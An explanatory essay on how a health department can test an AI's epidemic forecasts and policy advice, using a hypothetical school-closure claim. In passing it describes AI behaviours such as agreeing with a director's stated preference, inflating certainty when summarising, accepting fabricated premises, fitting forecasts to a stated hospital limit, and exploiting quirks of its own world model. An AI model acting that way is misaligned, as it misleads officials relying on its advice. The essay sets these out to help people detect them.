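Winning every forecasting contest would not show that an AI's advice on schools is sound. In the invented state, the claim that closing schools cuts the peak by 30% depends on the counterfactual, which is the outcome of the option the state does not choose. Nobody will ever see that outcome.

The missing outcome also makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose the AI warns that admissions will peak at 2,000 a week if schools stay open, the state closes them, and the peak is 900. No one can observe what the peak would have been with schools open, so critics will say the AI exaggerated and supporters will say the closure worked better than expected. An official who judges advisers by how events turned out may blame one whose warning people heeded, or credit one whose measures did nothing.

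### Forecasting skill without knowledge of causes

A system can forecast well and still be wrong about the effect of a policy. Suppose that in past waves governments closed schools and banned large gatherings in the same week, and growth in admissions fell from 50% a week to 10%. A system that has learned this pattern will forecast well whenever governments do both again, but it cannot learn from those data how much of the fall came from closing schools. If all of it came from the ban on gatherings, closing schools alone would leave growth at 50%.

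Timing can mislead in a similar way. Governments tend to act when admissions are climbing fast, which may be shortly before a wave peaks on its own. A system that compares admissions before and after a closure will then attribute the fall to the closure, even though it would have happened anyway. This error won't make the system's forecasts less accurate, because admissions do fall after the closure, but it will make its advice about closures worse.

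A forecasting model may need little information about policy. In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) tested several models with and without information on the restrictions in force. On held-out US data from the Omicron wave, EARTH's error at the peak was 0.468 without this information and 0.451 with it. MechBayes improved much more, from 0.980 to 0.630, but was still less accurate than EARTH without the information. An official choosing between MechBayes with policy information and EARTH without it would have picked EARTH if they had judged by forecast error.

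### Testing scenario projections

Modellers normally use scenario projections to compare policies. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of them between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 3 to 12 months. Almost every round had four scenarios, which combined two values for each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

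A projection can be wrong because its assumptions did not come true, or because the model would have been wrong even if they had. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues examined these two sources of error separately in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023).

To judge the assumptions, they checked whether the real value of each factor fell between the two values assumed in that round. It did for 14 of the 19 factors they had data on, out of 28 in total. The main problem was new variants. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that no scenario had included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

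To judge the models, the team discarded the weeks after such a variant took over and kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. In these, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome about 79% of the time, compared with only about 40% for a typical single model. The ensemble's WIS was 39% to 58% better than the baseline's, depending on the target. But the ensemble identified only 24% of the periods in which numbers were rising.

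The separation helps to explain some failures. For the Delta wave, the hub assumed roughly the right transmissibility, yet its projections were the worst of any period, so most of the error came from other parts of the models. For the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were good. The team also expected the scenarios closest to reality to score best, but they did so in only 57% of comparisons. In the rest, the ensemble's projections may have been accurate only because wrong assumptions offset errors in the models.

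A health department can use the same method on an AI. It should ask for the assumptions behind each projection as numbers it can look up later, such as school attendance or the share of infections from a new variant. It can then score the projection for the weeks when those assumptions held. The 40% coverage of single models is a reason to be wary of an AI's range even in those weeks, since an AI is usually a single model too.

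This method still does not test the 30% reduction. Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to evaluate the hub's assumptions about restrictions, and they did not try to assess the differences between scenarios with and without an intervention. The accuracy of a projection does not show whether the estimated difference is correct. If an AI projects a peak of 4,000 with schools open and 2,800 with schools closed, and the state closes its schools and sees a peak of 1,400, the projection was twice the actual peak. The 30% reduction could still be correct, because the same error may have doubled both projected peaks. Another AI might project exactly 1,400 for closed schools but misjudge the effect of closing them because its projection for open schools is badly wrong.

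### The 2025–26 outlook

CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* is a more recent check on scenario projections. In August 2025, the agency modelled the coming COVID-19 season with and without a new variant that could partly escape immunity. The median projected date for the peak was 10 January 2026, and the actual peak came in the week ending 3 January. CDC was much further off on the size of the peak, which it expected to be similar to or higher than the previous winter's 4.2 admissions per 100,000 people but was actually 2.0. In its December update, weeks before the peak, CDC still expected one similar to the previous winter's.

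The accurate date is weaker evidence of skill than it looks. The previous winter's peak fell in the week ending 4 January 2025, so anyone who repeated last year's date would have done as well.

CDC offers several possible reasons for the overestimate. A large summer wave may have left more people immune, no variant with strong immune escape had spread widely, infections may have become less severe, and hospitals may have tested or reported less. Expecting a variant that doesn't appear is an error in the scenario, underestimating immunity is an error in the model, and reduced testing is a fault in the data. CDC does not say how much each contributed, so it is hard to tell from the overestimate what to correct.

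The headline forecast was more accurate. CDC had expected the combined peak for COVID-19, influenza and RSV to be within 20% of the previous season's, and it was 15% lower. An official who checked only that total would have missed that the COVID-19 peak was less than half the previous one. A correct total in an AI's advice can likewise hide an error in the part that a policy is supposed to change.

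### Asking many models about the same policies

Officials cannot learn the missing outcome from any count, but they can at least find out whether independent models agree about it. *Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management* (Shea, Runge and colleagues, 2020) proposes a procedure borrowed from research on expert judgement. The decision-maker gives every modelling group the same policies and goals. The groups first work alone, so that they do not follow a prominent team. They then see all the results without names, discuss why the results differ, and rerun their models alone, without having to reach a consensus.

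*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) reports a mid-2020 trial of this procedure, in which 16 groups used 17 models to assess when a US county of 100,000 people should reopen its non-essential workplaces. The options were immediately, two weeks after cases peaked, once cases had fallen to 5% of the peak, or not for six months. The groups gave probabilities for five outcomes under each option, including deaths, peak hospital demand and days of closure. The organisers derived the rankings from these probabilities instead of asking the groups to vote.

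The discussion between rounds exposed some basic misunderstandings. In the first round, the groups gave very different counts of closed days for the option of staying closed throughout, because they had started counting from different dates. In the second round, they all gave the same number.

For all the health outcomes, the combined results ranked staying closed first, then waiting for 5%, then waiting two weeks, then opening at once. The median number of infections was 8,527 with workplaces closed and 48,100 with immediate opening. The individual models produced mostly the same order but widely different numbers. The organisers looked for an assumption that would reverse the choice and found no obvious one. They had hoped that waiting for 5% would protect health almost as well as staying closed, with far fewer days of closure, but it did not.

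The combined results also included risks that a ranking leaves out. Median peak hospital demand was similar for staying closed and for reopening two weeks after the peak, but the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11% for staying closed and 34% for reopening.

The models' agreement surprised Shea and colleagues, given how little anyone knew about the virus. But in most epidemic models, closing workplaces reduces contacts and therefore infections, so the models may have agreed partly because they shared this assumption. The team also compared the projections with results from 84 real counties that had kept stay-at-home orders. The median number of deaths was 48 in the counties and 73 in the projections, which is fairly close. But this comparison checks only the option those counties chose, and cannot show how many people would have died if they had opened.

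Models can agree on how to rank several measures without agreeing on the size of each measure's effect, and that ranking is still useful to a department that has to choose among them. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes how election rules can combine rankings without treating the models' numbers as comparable. The study found that adding noisy models hardly changed the choice, while adding biased ones affected its robustness. Copies of one AI are likely to share the same biases, which is another reason not to count them as a panel.

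But the 30% is a claim about size, which the models disagreed on. The procedure is also slow. The trial took about two months, although the Scenario Modeling Hub later produced emergency results on Omicron in rounds just over two weeks apart.

### AI systems that recommend policies

Some researchers now build AI systems specifically to recommend policies, and report large gains. In EpiWorld, Memon and colleagues' system, a language model proposes restrictions for each US state, such as masks, testing or closures. A second model, which the team calls a world model, is trained on past data and predicts their effects. The system stores lessons from these simulated outcomes for later decisions, while fixed public health rules define which measures are acceptable.

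On US data from the Omicron wave, EpiWorld's policies cut simulated hospital admissions over eight weeks by 59% compared with the historical policies. The best rival method achieved 38%. The world model produced all of these outcomes, since nobody ever tried the policies. The team reports 406 admissions per 100,000 people under the historical policies and 1,544 with no restrictions, which would mean the historical restrictions prevented about three quarters of admissions. That no-restrictions figure was not observed either. If the world model exaggerates the effect of restrictions, it will also exaggerate the benefit of better ones.

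Memon and colleagues recognised that a system might exploit quirks of its own world model, so they replayed the policies in a separate simulator. The reduction there was 26%, compared with 22% in the world model, and the methods ranked in the same order. However, this check covered only artificial COVID-19 data generated by that same simulator. It shows that the world model had learned the simulator well, but not that the simulator resembles a real epidemic. No such check was possible for the real US data.

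Two other results should worry officials enough to outweigh the reassurance of the 59%. The world model's 95% intervals contained only about 68% of outcomes. Outcomes also became 12% worse when the system applied lessons from the Omicron wave to a simulated first wave in a population without immunity. Officials will most want advice during the first wave of a new disease, when the available lessons all come from other epidemics. The team recommends a separate set of lessons for each setting, and says that its tests cannot replace evaluation in live use.

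In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each US state its own AI agent. The agents exchange information and decide when travellers from other states may arrive. In the main version, the number of travellers over several weeks stays the same and only the timing changes. The team tested this in a simulator fitted to data from April to December 2020. The abstract reports 39% fewer infections and 27% fewer deaths across states, while the detailed experiment with five states found 26% fewer infections and 34% fewer deaths.

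These are surprisingly large effects for a change in the timing of travel. Suppose 5,000 people in a state are infectious, and 10,000 visitors arrive in a week, of whom one in 200 is infectious. The visitors raise the number of infectious people by 50, or 1%. Delaying visitors can matter a lot before an epidemic has taken hold, but usually much less once the virus is spreading inside the state. An official should ask which part of the simulator produces the gain.

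In the same study, when the agents could instead halve the arrivals from one state of their choice, travellers went elsewhere, and infections rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. Shi and colleagues could see this side effect because their simulator included diverted travel. It could not have shown them, for example, that travellers ignored the rules, and they list this among the study's limits.

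Like any test of this kind, both studies therefore provide weak evidence about real policies. A measure's effect in a simulator depends on its builders' assumptions or on the confounded data it learned from, so a good result mostly shows that the AI is good at finding the best policy in that simulator. Replaying history adds real data, but only for the policies that governments adopted. The effects of any other policy the AI recommends still have to be simulated.

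Simulator tests can still rule out bad advisers, because an AI that makes things worse in a simulator built for its benefit is unlikely to do better in a real epidemic. The tests can also reveal side effects nobody had thought of, as with the diverted travellers.

### Checking the claim about schools

Before accepting or rejecting the 30% figure, the state's department should find out exactly what it means, including whose peak would fall, when the closure would start, and what happens after the four weeks. Even "closing schools" is ambiguous. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* reports that in some studies of closures, staff stayed at work and only the pupils went home.

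The next step is to list the assumptions behind the number. *The Effects of School Closures on Influenza Outbreaks and Pandemics* (Jackson, Mangtani and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 45 simulation studies. The models typically predicted that closures would cut the peak by 20% to 60%, so 30% looks unremarkable. But the range is wide because the results depend heavily on the assumptions, as these four models show.

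| Assumption | Effect on the peak |
|---|---|
| Reproduction number of 1.5, 2.0 or 2.5 | Cut of 78%, 48% or 32% |
| Closure at 100 or at 1,000 daily cases per 100,000 people | Cut of 42% or 21% |
| Contacts at home and in the community double | Rise of 27% |
| Two-week closure when 1% of people are infected, reproduction number 2.4 | Rise of 13% |

The first row matters for the invented state because the reproduction number there could be about 1.3 or about 1.8, depending on how long it takes one infection to lead to the next. Without knowing which is right, nobody can say whether closure would have a large effect or only a moderate one.

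Jackson and colleagues add that modellers rarely used data to set the assumed effect on contacts. *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand, Central Texas*, for example, reports that closing schools in its COVID-19 model reduced daily contacts by 26% for people aged 5 to 17 and by 9% for adults under 65. The department should ask the AI for its equivalent figures. If the AI cannot provide any, the 30% probably comes from something it has read rather than from a calculation about this state.

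### Evidence from places that closed their schools

A randomised trial would give the best evidence, but researchers have mostly had to rely on natural experiments, in which some places closed their schools and similar ones did not. The results for COVID-19 conflict. *No causal effect of school closures in Japan* (Fukumoto, McClean and Nakagawa, 2021) compared municipalities that closed their schools in spring 2020 with matched ones that kept them open, and found no effect on the spread. *Shut and re-open* (Stage, Shingleton and colleagues, 2021) studied Denmark, Norway, Sweden and German states, and found that the epidemic's growth slowed about seven days after schools closed.

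Officials should check the results of such studies and not rely on their titles. *School closures help reduce the spread of COVID-19* (Mueed, Aliani and colleagues, 2022) compared Islamabad, which closed its schools completely, with Peshawar, which closed them partly. After ten days, Islamabad had 89 fewer daily cases than the comparison implied. The 95% confidence interval ran from 196 fewer to 18 more, so the data are compatible with no effect.

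*School in the time of Covid* describes a review by Walsh and colleagues that helps explain the conflict. Studies at high risk of bias generally reported large reductions in transmission. Of the 14 studies at lower risk, six found no effect, six found a reduction and two had mixed results. The effect of closing schools is hard to isolate, largely because governments closed businesses in the same weeks. The evidence is stronger for influenza, since an earlier review of 79 field studies found compelling evidence that closures could reduce transmission, especially among children. The department would need to know early how much children spread a new disease.

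Even a perfect natural experiment of this kind would not confirm the 30% figure, because these studies mostly measure infections or their growth over a few weeks, while the AI's claim is about the peak in hospital admissions. Estimating that peak from the study results would still require a model.

### Rerunning the claim in other models

The department should therefore give the same question to modellers who have no connection with the AI. Their models should be unrelated, because rerunning the same model can find coding errors and results that the first team did not emphasise, but it inherits the model's assumptions. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) independently reran the Imperial College model that had informed British policy. According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, the rerun suggested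 that restricting younger people would lower peak demand for intensive care but lead to more deaths in later waves.

In *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, Ragonnet, Hughes and colleagues (2025) modelled what would have happened in 74 countries if schools had stayed open from 2020 to 2022. Their median estimates of how closures affected peak hospital pressure ranged from an 89% reduction in Brazil to a 19% increase in Indonesia. The median estimate was a reduction in 72 countries, but the 95% interval included only reductions in just 13.

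The estimated effect of a policy also depends on which outcome is measured. *Optimization of school closures during an Omicron epidemic in Hong Kong* estimates that closures reduced deaths by 35%, hospitalisations by 17% and infections by 11%. In a simulation of the 2009 influenza pandemic in a Japanese city, *Substantial Impact of School Closure on the Transmission Dynamics* reports that closures reduced the number of infected students at the peak by up to 24%, but the total number by only 8%. An AI could present any of these figures as "the effect of closing schools".

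Together, the models suggest that closing schools would probably lower the state's peak, but they give no good reason to prefer an estimate of 30% to one of 10% or 50%. If closure would be worthwhile even for a 10% reduction, the department does not need the exact figure. If it would be worthwhile only for a reduction of 30% or more, the case for it is weak.

### Finding the assumption that reverses the advice

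The most useful thing to ask of any model is what would have to be true for closure to do no good. For contacts outside school, a short calculation is enough. If a share s of transmission happens in schools, and closure removes all of it but raises transmission everywhere else by a fraction x, then total transmission changes by the factor:

(1 − s) × (1 + x)

Closing schools has no benefit if it raises transmission elsewhere by s ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of transmission that schools account for. That is a rise of 25% if schools account for 20% of transmission, and about 11% if they account for 10%. The department can then ask people who know the state's families whether children would stay at home or spend the day with friends and grandparents.

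Ragonnet and colleagues tested a milder version of this by assuming 20% more effective contacts within households during closures. The estimated benefits shrank in most countries, but the main conclusions hardly changed. Extra contact may therefore not reverse the advice if it occurs only at home, although it could if it occurs everywhere.

Their results for Indonesia suggest another reversal. In the model, school closures prevented a large wave in 2020, so fewer people were immune when the more severe Delta variant arrived. Whether the closures helped overall therefore depended on a variant that nobody could have predicted at the time.

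The length of the closure could also undermine the 30% figure. Suppose closure cuts transmission by a fifth, and infections take ten days to pass on. Weekly growth in admissions then falls from 50% to about 28%. After four weeks, the state would have about 1,070 admissions a week instead of 2,025, which is 47% fewer. But if growth then returns to its old rate, the closure will have delayed the epidemic by only about 11 days, and the eventual peak could be nearly as high as it would have been without closure. A delay can still be valuable if the state uses it to vaccinate people or open wards, but then the advice should include that plan.

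### Early signs and staggered closures

Before it closes any schools, the department should write down what it would expect to see if the claim were false. Surveys and mobility data could show within days whether children are mixing elsewhere. If the claim is true, cases among children should slow before admissions do. If infections take five to ten days to pass on, cutting transmission by a fifth would reduce weekly growth in admissions to between 10% and 28%, once the closure has had time to affect them. Growth that stays above 40% for two weeks after that point would count strongly against the AI's claim.

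If the spread slowed after schools closed, that would be weaker evidence in favour of closing them, because people may have become more cautious at the same time. The state can deal with this by closing schools in some districts before others and comparing them. German states stagger their summer holidays every year, which allows a similar comparison. Researchers have used it to study school reopenings and found little evidence that they increased the spread of COVID-19. But *Reopening schools in a context of low COVID-19 contagion* notes that Germans travel widely in summer and that the country was testing more and more travellers at the time, either of which could have distorted the comparison.

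A health department can avoid some of these problems by choosing at random which districts close schools first and testing at the same rate everywhere. Suppose a state has 20 similar districts and closes schools in ten of them two weeks early. Each group of ten starts with 200 admissions a week. Once the closure begins to affect admissions, they grow 50% a week in the open districts and 28% in the closed ones. Two weeks later, the open districts have 450 admissions a week and the closed ones about 330. Chance variation in the counts would rarely produce a gap that large, although real differences between districts could produce one or hide it. People also cross district borders, which tends to make the gap smaller than the true effect.

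If the department is confident that closing schools would save lives and can close them all at once, it would be unethical to delay closure in some districts for the sake of an experiment. Staggering is easier to justify when officials are unsure whether closure helps, when they can't arrange childcare for essential workers everywhere in the same week, or when they are reopening schools. Staggering may also do little harm to health. *Model-Based Comprehensive Analysis of School Closure Policies for Mitigating Influenza Epidemics* (Fumanelli, Ajelli and colleagues, 2016) found that closing school by school and closing whole counties could reduce the peak by similar amounts, though this was a model of influenza in which outbreaks triggered the closures.

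Staggering also lets the department score part of the advice. Before the first closure, it can ask the AI to forecast the gap in admissions between the early and late districts, with prediction intervals, and file the forecast as it would any other. If the AI predicts a gap of 120 and none appears, its 30% estimate loses its main support. If the gap appears, the department has learned that closure slows growth over a few weeks, but it still needs a model to estimate the effect on the peak.

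## Challenging confident and well-written advice

Officials will never be able to check an AI's claim that closing schools cuts an epidemic's peak by 30% against an actual outcome, so they have to question it. This is hard because, in experiments, people trust an AI's answer more when it is longer or sounds more confident, even when it is no more likely to be right.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 people answers from three older language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had to go by the text, much as an official does with advice on an unfamiliar epidemic. They were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations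 did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, a participant rated the correct answer higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their answers, which an official usually does not see, were more informative than their explanations. They ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. When the researchers matched the wording to those probabilities, so that a model wrote "I am not sure" when its probability was low, people were better at judging whether the models' answers were correct, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

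Explanations can also make people follow bad advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people make predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course, with the help of a language model's predictions. Those who also read the model's explanations followed its predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and were no more accurate overall. Stated certainty also affects people's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were clearly more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not affect participants' confidence in their decisions, but the AI's certainty did. Participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty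 was high and 5.6 when it was low.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a language model argued for an assigned answer to a reasoning question in a live chat. Participants who saw the correct answer after each chat followed an always-wrong model 21% of the time and an always-right model 67% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time, and the always-right model did no better. Participants also followed language models more often than human advisers (83% against 65%). The questions were deliberately hard and many participants were students, so the exact figures will not apply to a health department. But the department also needs feedback to recognize bad advice, and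 it gets feedback on admissions two weeks late and will never get any on schools.

Warnings are a weak remedy for convincing but wrong advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested them on people seeking health information. Those who read about the risks trusted language models less (2.7 on a five-point scale, against 3.1), but were just as confident that they knew when to rely on them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a small study involving research questions, an interface that showed the evidence for each claim also lowered trust, but did not significantly change how much people relied on the answers. A department therefore needs checks that work even when its staff find the advice convincing.

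### How language models state their own uncertainty

Asking an AI to state its confidence as a number, to get around its persuasive prose, can make overconfidence worse. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a language model on cases in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, but in 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale. Other models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to treat "95% confident" as a measurement.

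Chatbots can also make a forecast sound more certain when they summarise it. An analyst may ask a chatbot to shorten a modelling report, and a colleague may then ask another chatbot to turn the summary into a briefing. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five language models rewrite scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewritten texts expressed a different degree of certainty from the original. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In one case, the original listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the rewritten text gave it as the cause.

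Repeated rewriting made the problem worse in the medical texts. One model made 20% of them sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions to the models reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Several of the models were small and cheap, and another language model rated the certainty of the texts. Its ratings were closer to the human readers' consensus than the average reader's were, although the readers often disagreed. The department can avoid most of the damage by attaching the original forecast, with its intervals, to every summary.

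Language models can contribute to well-calibrated forecasts if something else sets the width of the intervals. Chae, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents*, built such a system for hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. One language model reads school calendars, weather summaries and surveillance reports, and gives a score from −1 to 1 for their likely effect on transmission. A second uses that score and past case counts to produce a central forecast and an uncertainty score, u, from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then gives the standard deviation, the typical distance between forecast and outcome:

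Standard deviation = central forecast × v × (1 + u)

Here v is the median weekly change in cases over the past eight weeks, kept between 5% and 50%. The language model can therefore widen the interval to at most double the width calculated from recent changes, but cannot narrow it below that width. In tests on past data from Hong Kong and the Chinese city of Lishui, the 90% intervals contained about 85% to 100% of outcomes.

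The formula would work less well in the invented state, because it treats steady growth as volatility. If admissions have grown by half each week for two months, v is 50%, and a forecast of 600 admissions for next week would have a standard deviation of at least 300, which is too wide to be much use. A formula with good coverage in ordinary seasons may not give useful intervals in a fast-growing epidemic.

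### A modelling manuscript for $1.57

A complete modelling paper, with a literature review, equations, simulations and charts, used to be evidence that people had spent weeks on a problem. *EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of AI agents that produces such a paper from a single question in about 20 minutes, for about $1.57. The agents search the literature, choose a model, write and run the simulation code, analyse the results and draft the manuscript.

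Every run in the main tests ended with a finished paper, but the average task success rate was 79%, so a finished paper is weak evidence that the agents did the work correctly. Human reviewers gave the results about 8 out of 10, so many of the papers were probably quite good, which makes the faulty ones harder to spot. The team used GPT-4.1, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes and write even more polished papers.

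The system's output format also requires its agents to defend their choices against criticisms they might face. A section that answers objections is therefore not a sign that somebody, such as a referee or a sceptical colleague, raised them, as it normally would be.

A few signs of quality are still hard to produce. For example, nobody can put together a year-long record of forecasts, each filed in advance, in 20 minutes. The department should give weight to that kind of record and very little to the length of the report, the number of references or the quality of the charts.

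### Replacing stated confidence with measured confidence

Only 12 of the AI's 20 past forecasts for the department had a 95% interval that contained the outcome. The department can use this 60% coverage to correct the new forecast of 780 to 1,020 admissions.

The simplest correction assumes that admissions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the AI's median of 900. The AI's 95% interval extends 120 admissions to either side. Since 95% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, the interval implies a standard deviation of 120 ÷ 1.96, or about 61. If the interval actually contains the outcome only 60% of the time, the standard deviation is 120 ÷ 0.84, or about 143, because 60% of outcomes fall within 0.84 standard deviations.

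A true 95% interval then extends 280 (1.96 × 143) on either side of the median, from 620 to 1,180. The hospitals' limit of 1,000 is 100 above the median, which is 1.63 of the original standard deviations but only 0.70 of the corrected ones. The chance of exceeding the limit therefore rises from 5% to 24%.

This correction's weakest assumption is that 20 forecasts are enough to measure coverage. Even if the 20 were independent, 12 successes would be compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 36% to 81%.

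| True coverage of the AI's 95% intervals | Corrected 95% interval | Chance of more than 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as stated | 780–1,020 | 5% |
| 81% | 720–1,080 | 14% |
| 60% | 620–1,180 | 24% |
| 36% | 400–1,400 | 35% |

So the figure of 24% is rough, but even the most favourable row that fits the record gives nearly three times the original risk.

The correction also assumes that the AI's forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low. If so, the chance of more than 1,020 admissions is 20%, half of the 40% of past outcomes that fell outside the interval. If all eight misses were above the interval, the chance based on the past record is 40%, and the department should raise the whole forecast as well as widen the interval. The shape of the distribution matters less here. Epidemics grow by multiplication, so one could reasonably do the calculation on logarithms. That gives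 an interval of about 650 to 1,220, and the chance of exceeding the limit is still 24%.

The department can also adjust the interval without assuming a bell curve. For each of the 20 past forecasts, it divides the distance between the outcome and the median by half the width of the interval. A result above 1 is a miss if the interval is symmetrical. The department then multiplies the width of the new forecast's interval by the largest of the 20 results. If the largest is 2.5, the adjusted interval extends 300 to either side of the median, from 600 to 1,200. This works because, if nothing has changed, the new forecast has only a 1 in 21 chance of being the worst of the 21.

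Every version of the correction relies on the past forecasts being similar to the new one. If most of the 20 past forecasts came from quiet weeks, the corrected interval is probably still too narrow. The department should record the corrected interval alongside the AI's original so it can later check whether the correction helped.

### Checking the sources and the data

Correcting the interval does not test the claim about schools, so the department has to challenge that claim directly. The easiest way is to open the sources. For each one, a junior analyst can check in minutes whether it exists, whether it contains the number, and whether the number measures what the AI says it does. A study may well report a 30% cut in infections among pupils, which would not support a claim of a 30% cut in peak hospital admissions. The analyst should also compare the admissions figures the AI used with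 the department's own dated copy.

Officials should read the sources, not just notice that they are there. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when the support was weak.

Even an accurate quotation from an official source can mislead. Bloomberg Law's *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* reports that in November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that research had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. According to Axios (2025), the site had previously said that studies showed no connection. A chatbot that accurately repeated the new page would pass a source check and still give a bad answer. For important claims, the analyst should look for a second, independent source.

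This problem affects America.gov, the chatbot that the US government launched on 29 September 2026, promising that it would answer only from official sources. The next day, the epidemiologist and CBS News correspondent Céline Gounder published *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), which reports how the chatbot answered 37 questions on vaccines, autism and other topics. It got some right and some wrong.

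A test of this kind takes few resources and is much better at revealing errors than at proving reliability. One clear error proves that the system makes them, and several on the same topic show where not to use it. But even if a chatbot answered all 37 questions correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 8%, and that assumes the questions were a random sample of those officials actually ask. Testers usually choose questions they expect to be difficult, which helps them find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common those faults are. Larger tests can have the same problem. HealthDay (2026) reports that experts rated 49.6% of the answers from five chatbots as problematic, but the researchers had picked topics prone to misinformation and ran the test in February 2025, on models that are now old.

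Test results for a chatbot also go out of date quickly. On its first day, the America.gov chatbot answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election by citing official assessments. A day later, it declined to answer the same question, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Popular Information's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) reports that the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon, and was answering such questions again that evening. A department that relies on a chatbot should keep a fixed set of test questions, run it every week and after every update, and save the dated answers.

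### Asking again

Officials can next ask the same question in different words, each time in a new session so that the AI has no access to its earlier answers. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a study of patients' use of chatbots in which slight changes of wording often led to very different advice. Nobody knows how far this applies to epidemic forecasts from current models, but a department can test the AI it uses in an afternoon.

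Suppose the department asks the AI for the same forecast in ten different wordings, all with the same data, and the medians range from 700 to 1,150. That range is wider than the AI's stated 95% interval of 780 to 1,020, so the wording affects the forecast more than the stated uncertainty suggests it could vary. The department could use the middle of the ten answers, but it should not trust any of the ten intervals.

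Some of the new versions should contain a false premise. An analyst might cite a study that does not exist, or write that schools closed last Monday when the data supplied with the question show they are open. A reliable adviser would point out the mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a study in the *Lancet* in which the best chatbot accepted more than 10% of fabricated claims as true and the worst accepted more than half. Developers have since updated many of those models, so the department should run its own test.

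The analyst should also vary the director's apparent preference, writing in one session that the director is inclined to close schools and in another that the director is inclined to keep them open, and asking each time whether this is right. Belem and colleagues note earlier research in which language models adapted their answers to the user's beliefs. If the AI agrees with the director both times, its recommendation is not evidence for either choice.

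A system that passes all these tests may still be wrong, because it can give the same bad answer every time. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people who used language models to look things up noticed inconsistent answers more readily than incorrect ones.

### Asking what would change the answer

An official can ask the AI which assumption it would have to change to lower its answer from 30% to 10%. The assumptions it lists may have played no part in that answer, so an analyst should then change one of them in a new session and see whether the number changes.

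In one of the influenza models that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, closing schools cut the peak far less at a reproduction number of 2.5 than at 1.5. If the AI predicts a 30% cut in the peak for both values, it has probably not calculated the effect.

Software engineers use the same idea, called metamorphic testing, when they cannot know a program's correct output but do know how the output should change when the input does. It suits epidemic advice well because an official who cannot tell whether 900 is right can still say how it should change when an input changes.

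| Change to the question | What the forecast should do |
|---|---|
| Halve every weekly count in the record | Fall by about half |
| Ask for four weeks ahead instead of two | Have wider intervals |
| State that a tenth of last week's admissions are missing from the data | Rise |
| Double the hospitals' capacity | Stay the same |
| Leave out the name of the state | Stay about the same |

The question about capacity is particularly useful because the number of people who fall ill does not depend on how many beds there are, at least over two weeks. If the forecast stays just below whatever limit the analyst supplies, the AI is fitting its answer to the limit.

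The department can also add questions with known answers. In one test, EpidemIQs had to work out what share of people must be vaccinated at random to stop an epidemic with a reproduction number of 4, using a vaccine that fully prevents transmission. Each case would otherwise infect four people on average, and at least three of them must be immune, so the answer is 75%. An AI that gets this wrong should not be advising on schools, but a correct answer proves little because the formula is in textbooks.

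### Rebuilding the result

If the advice passes these tests and the decision is important enough, a separate team should try to reproduce the result from the data and the stated assumptions. The team should not be told the original answer, because knowing it might influence their choices.

An official can rebuild the forecast of 900 in a few minutes, because it extends growth of 50% a week. Converting its interval into growth rates is more revealing. To reach 780 in two weeks, admissions must grow by an average of 40% a week, and to reach 1,020, by 60%. The AI is in effect giving a 95% chance that average growth will stay between 40% and 60%. An official who could not judge the original interval can judge this one by comparing it with how much growth has varied from one fortnight to the next. The corrected interval of 620 to 1,180 corresponds to growth of between 24% and 72% a week.

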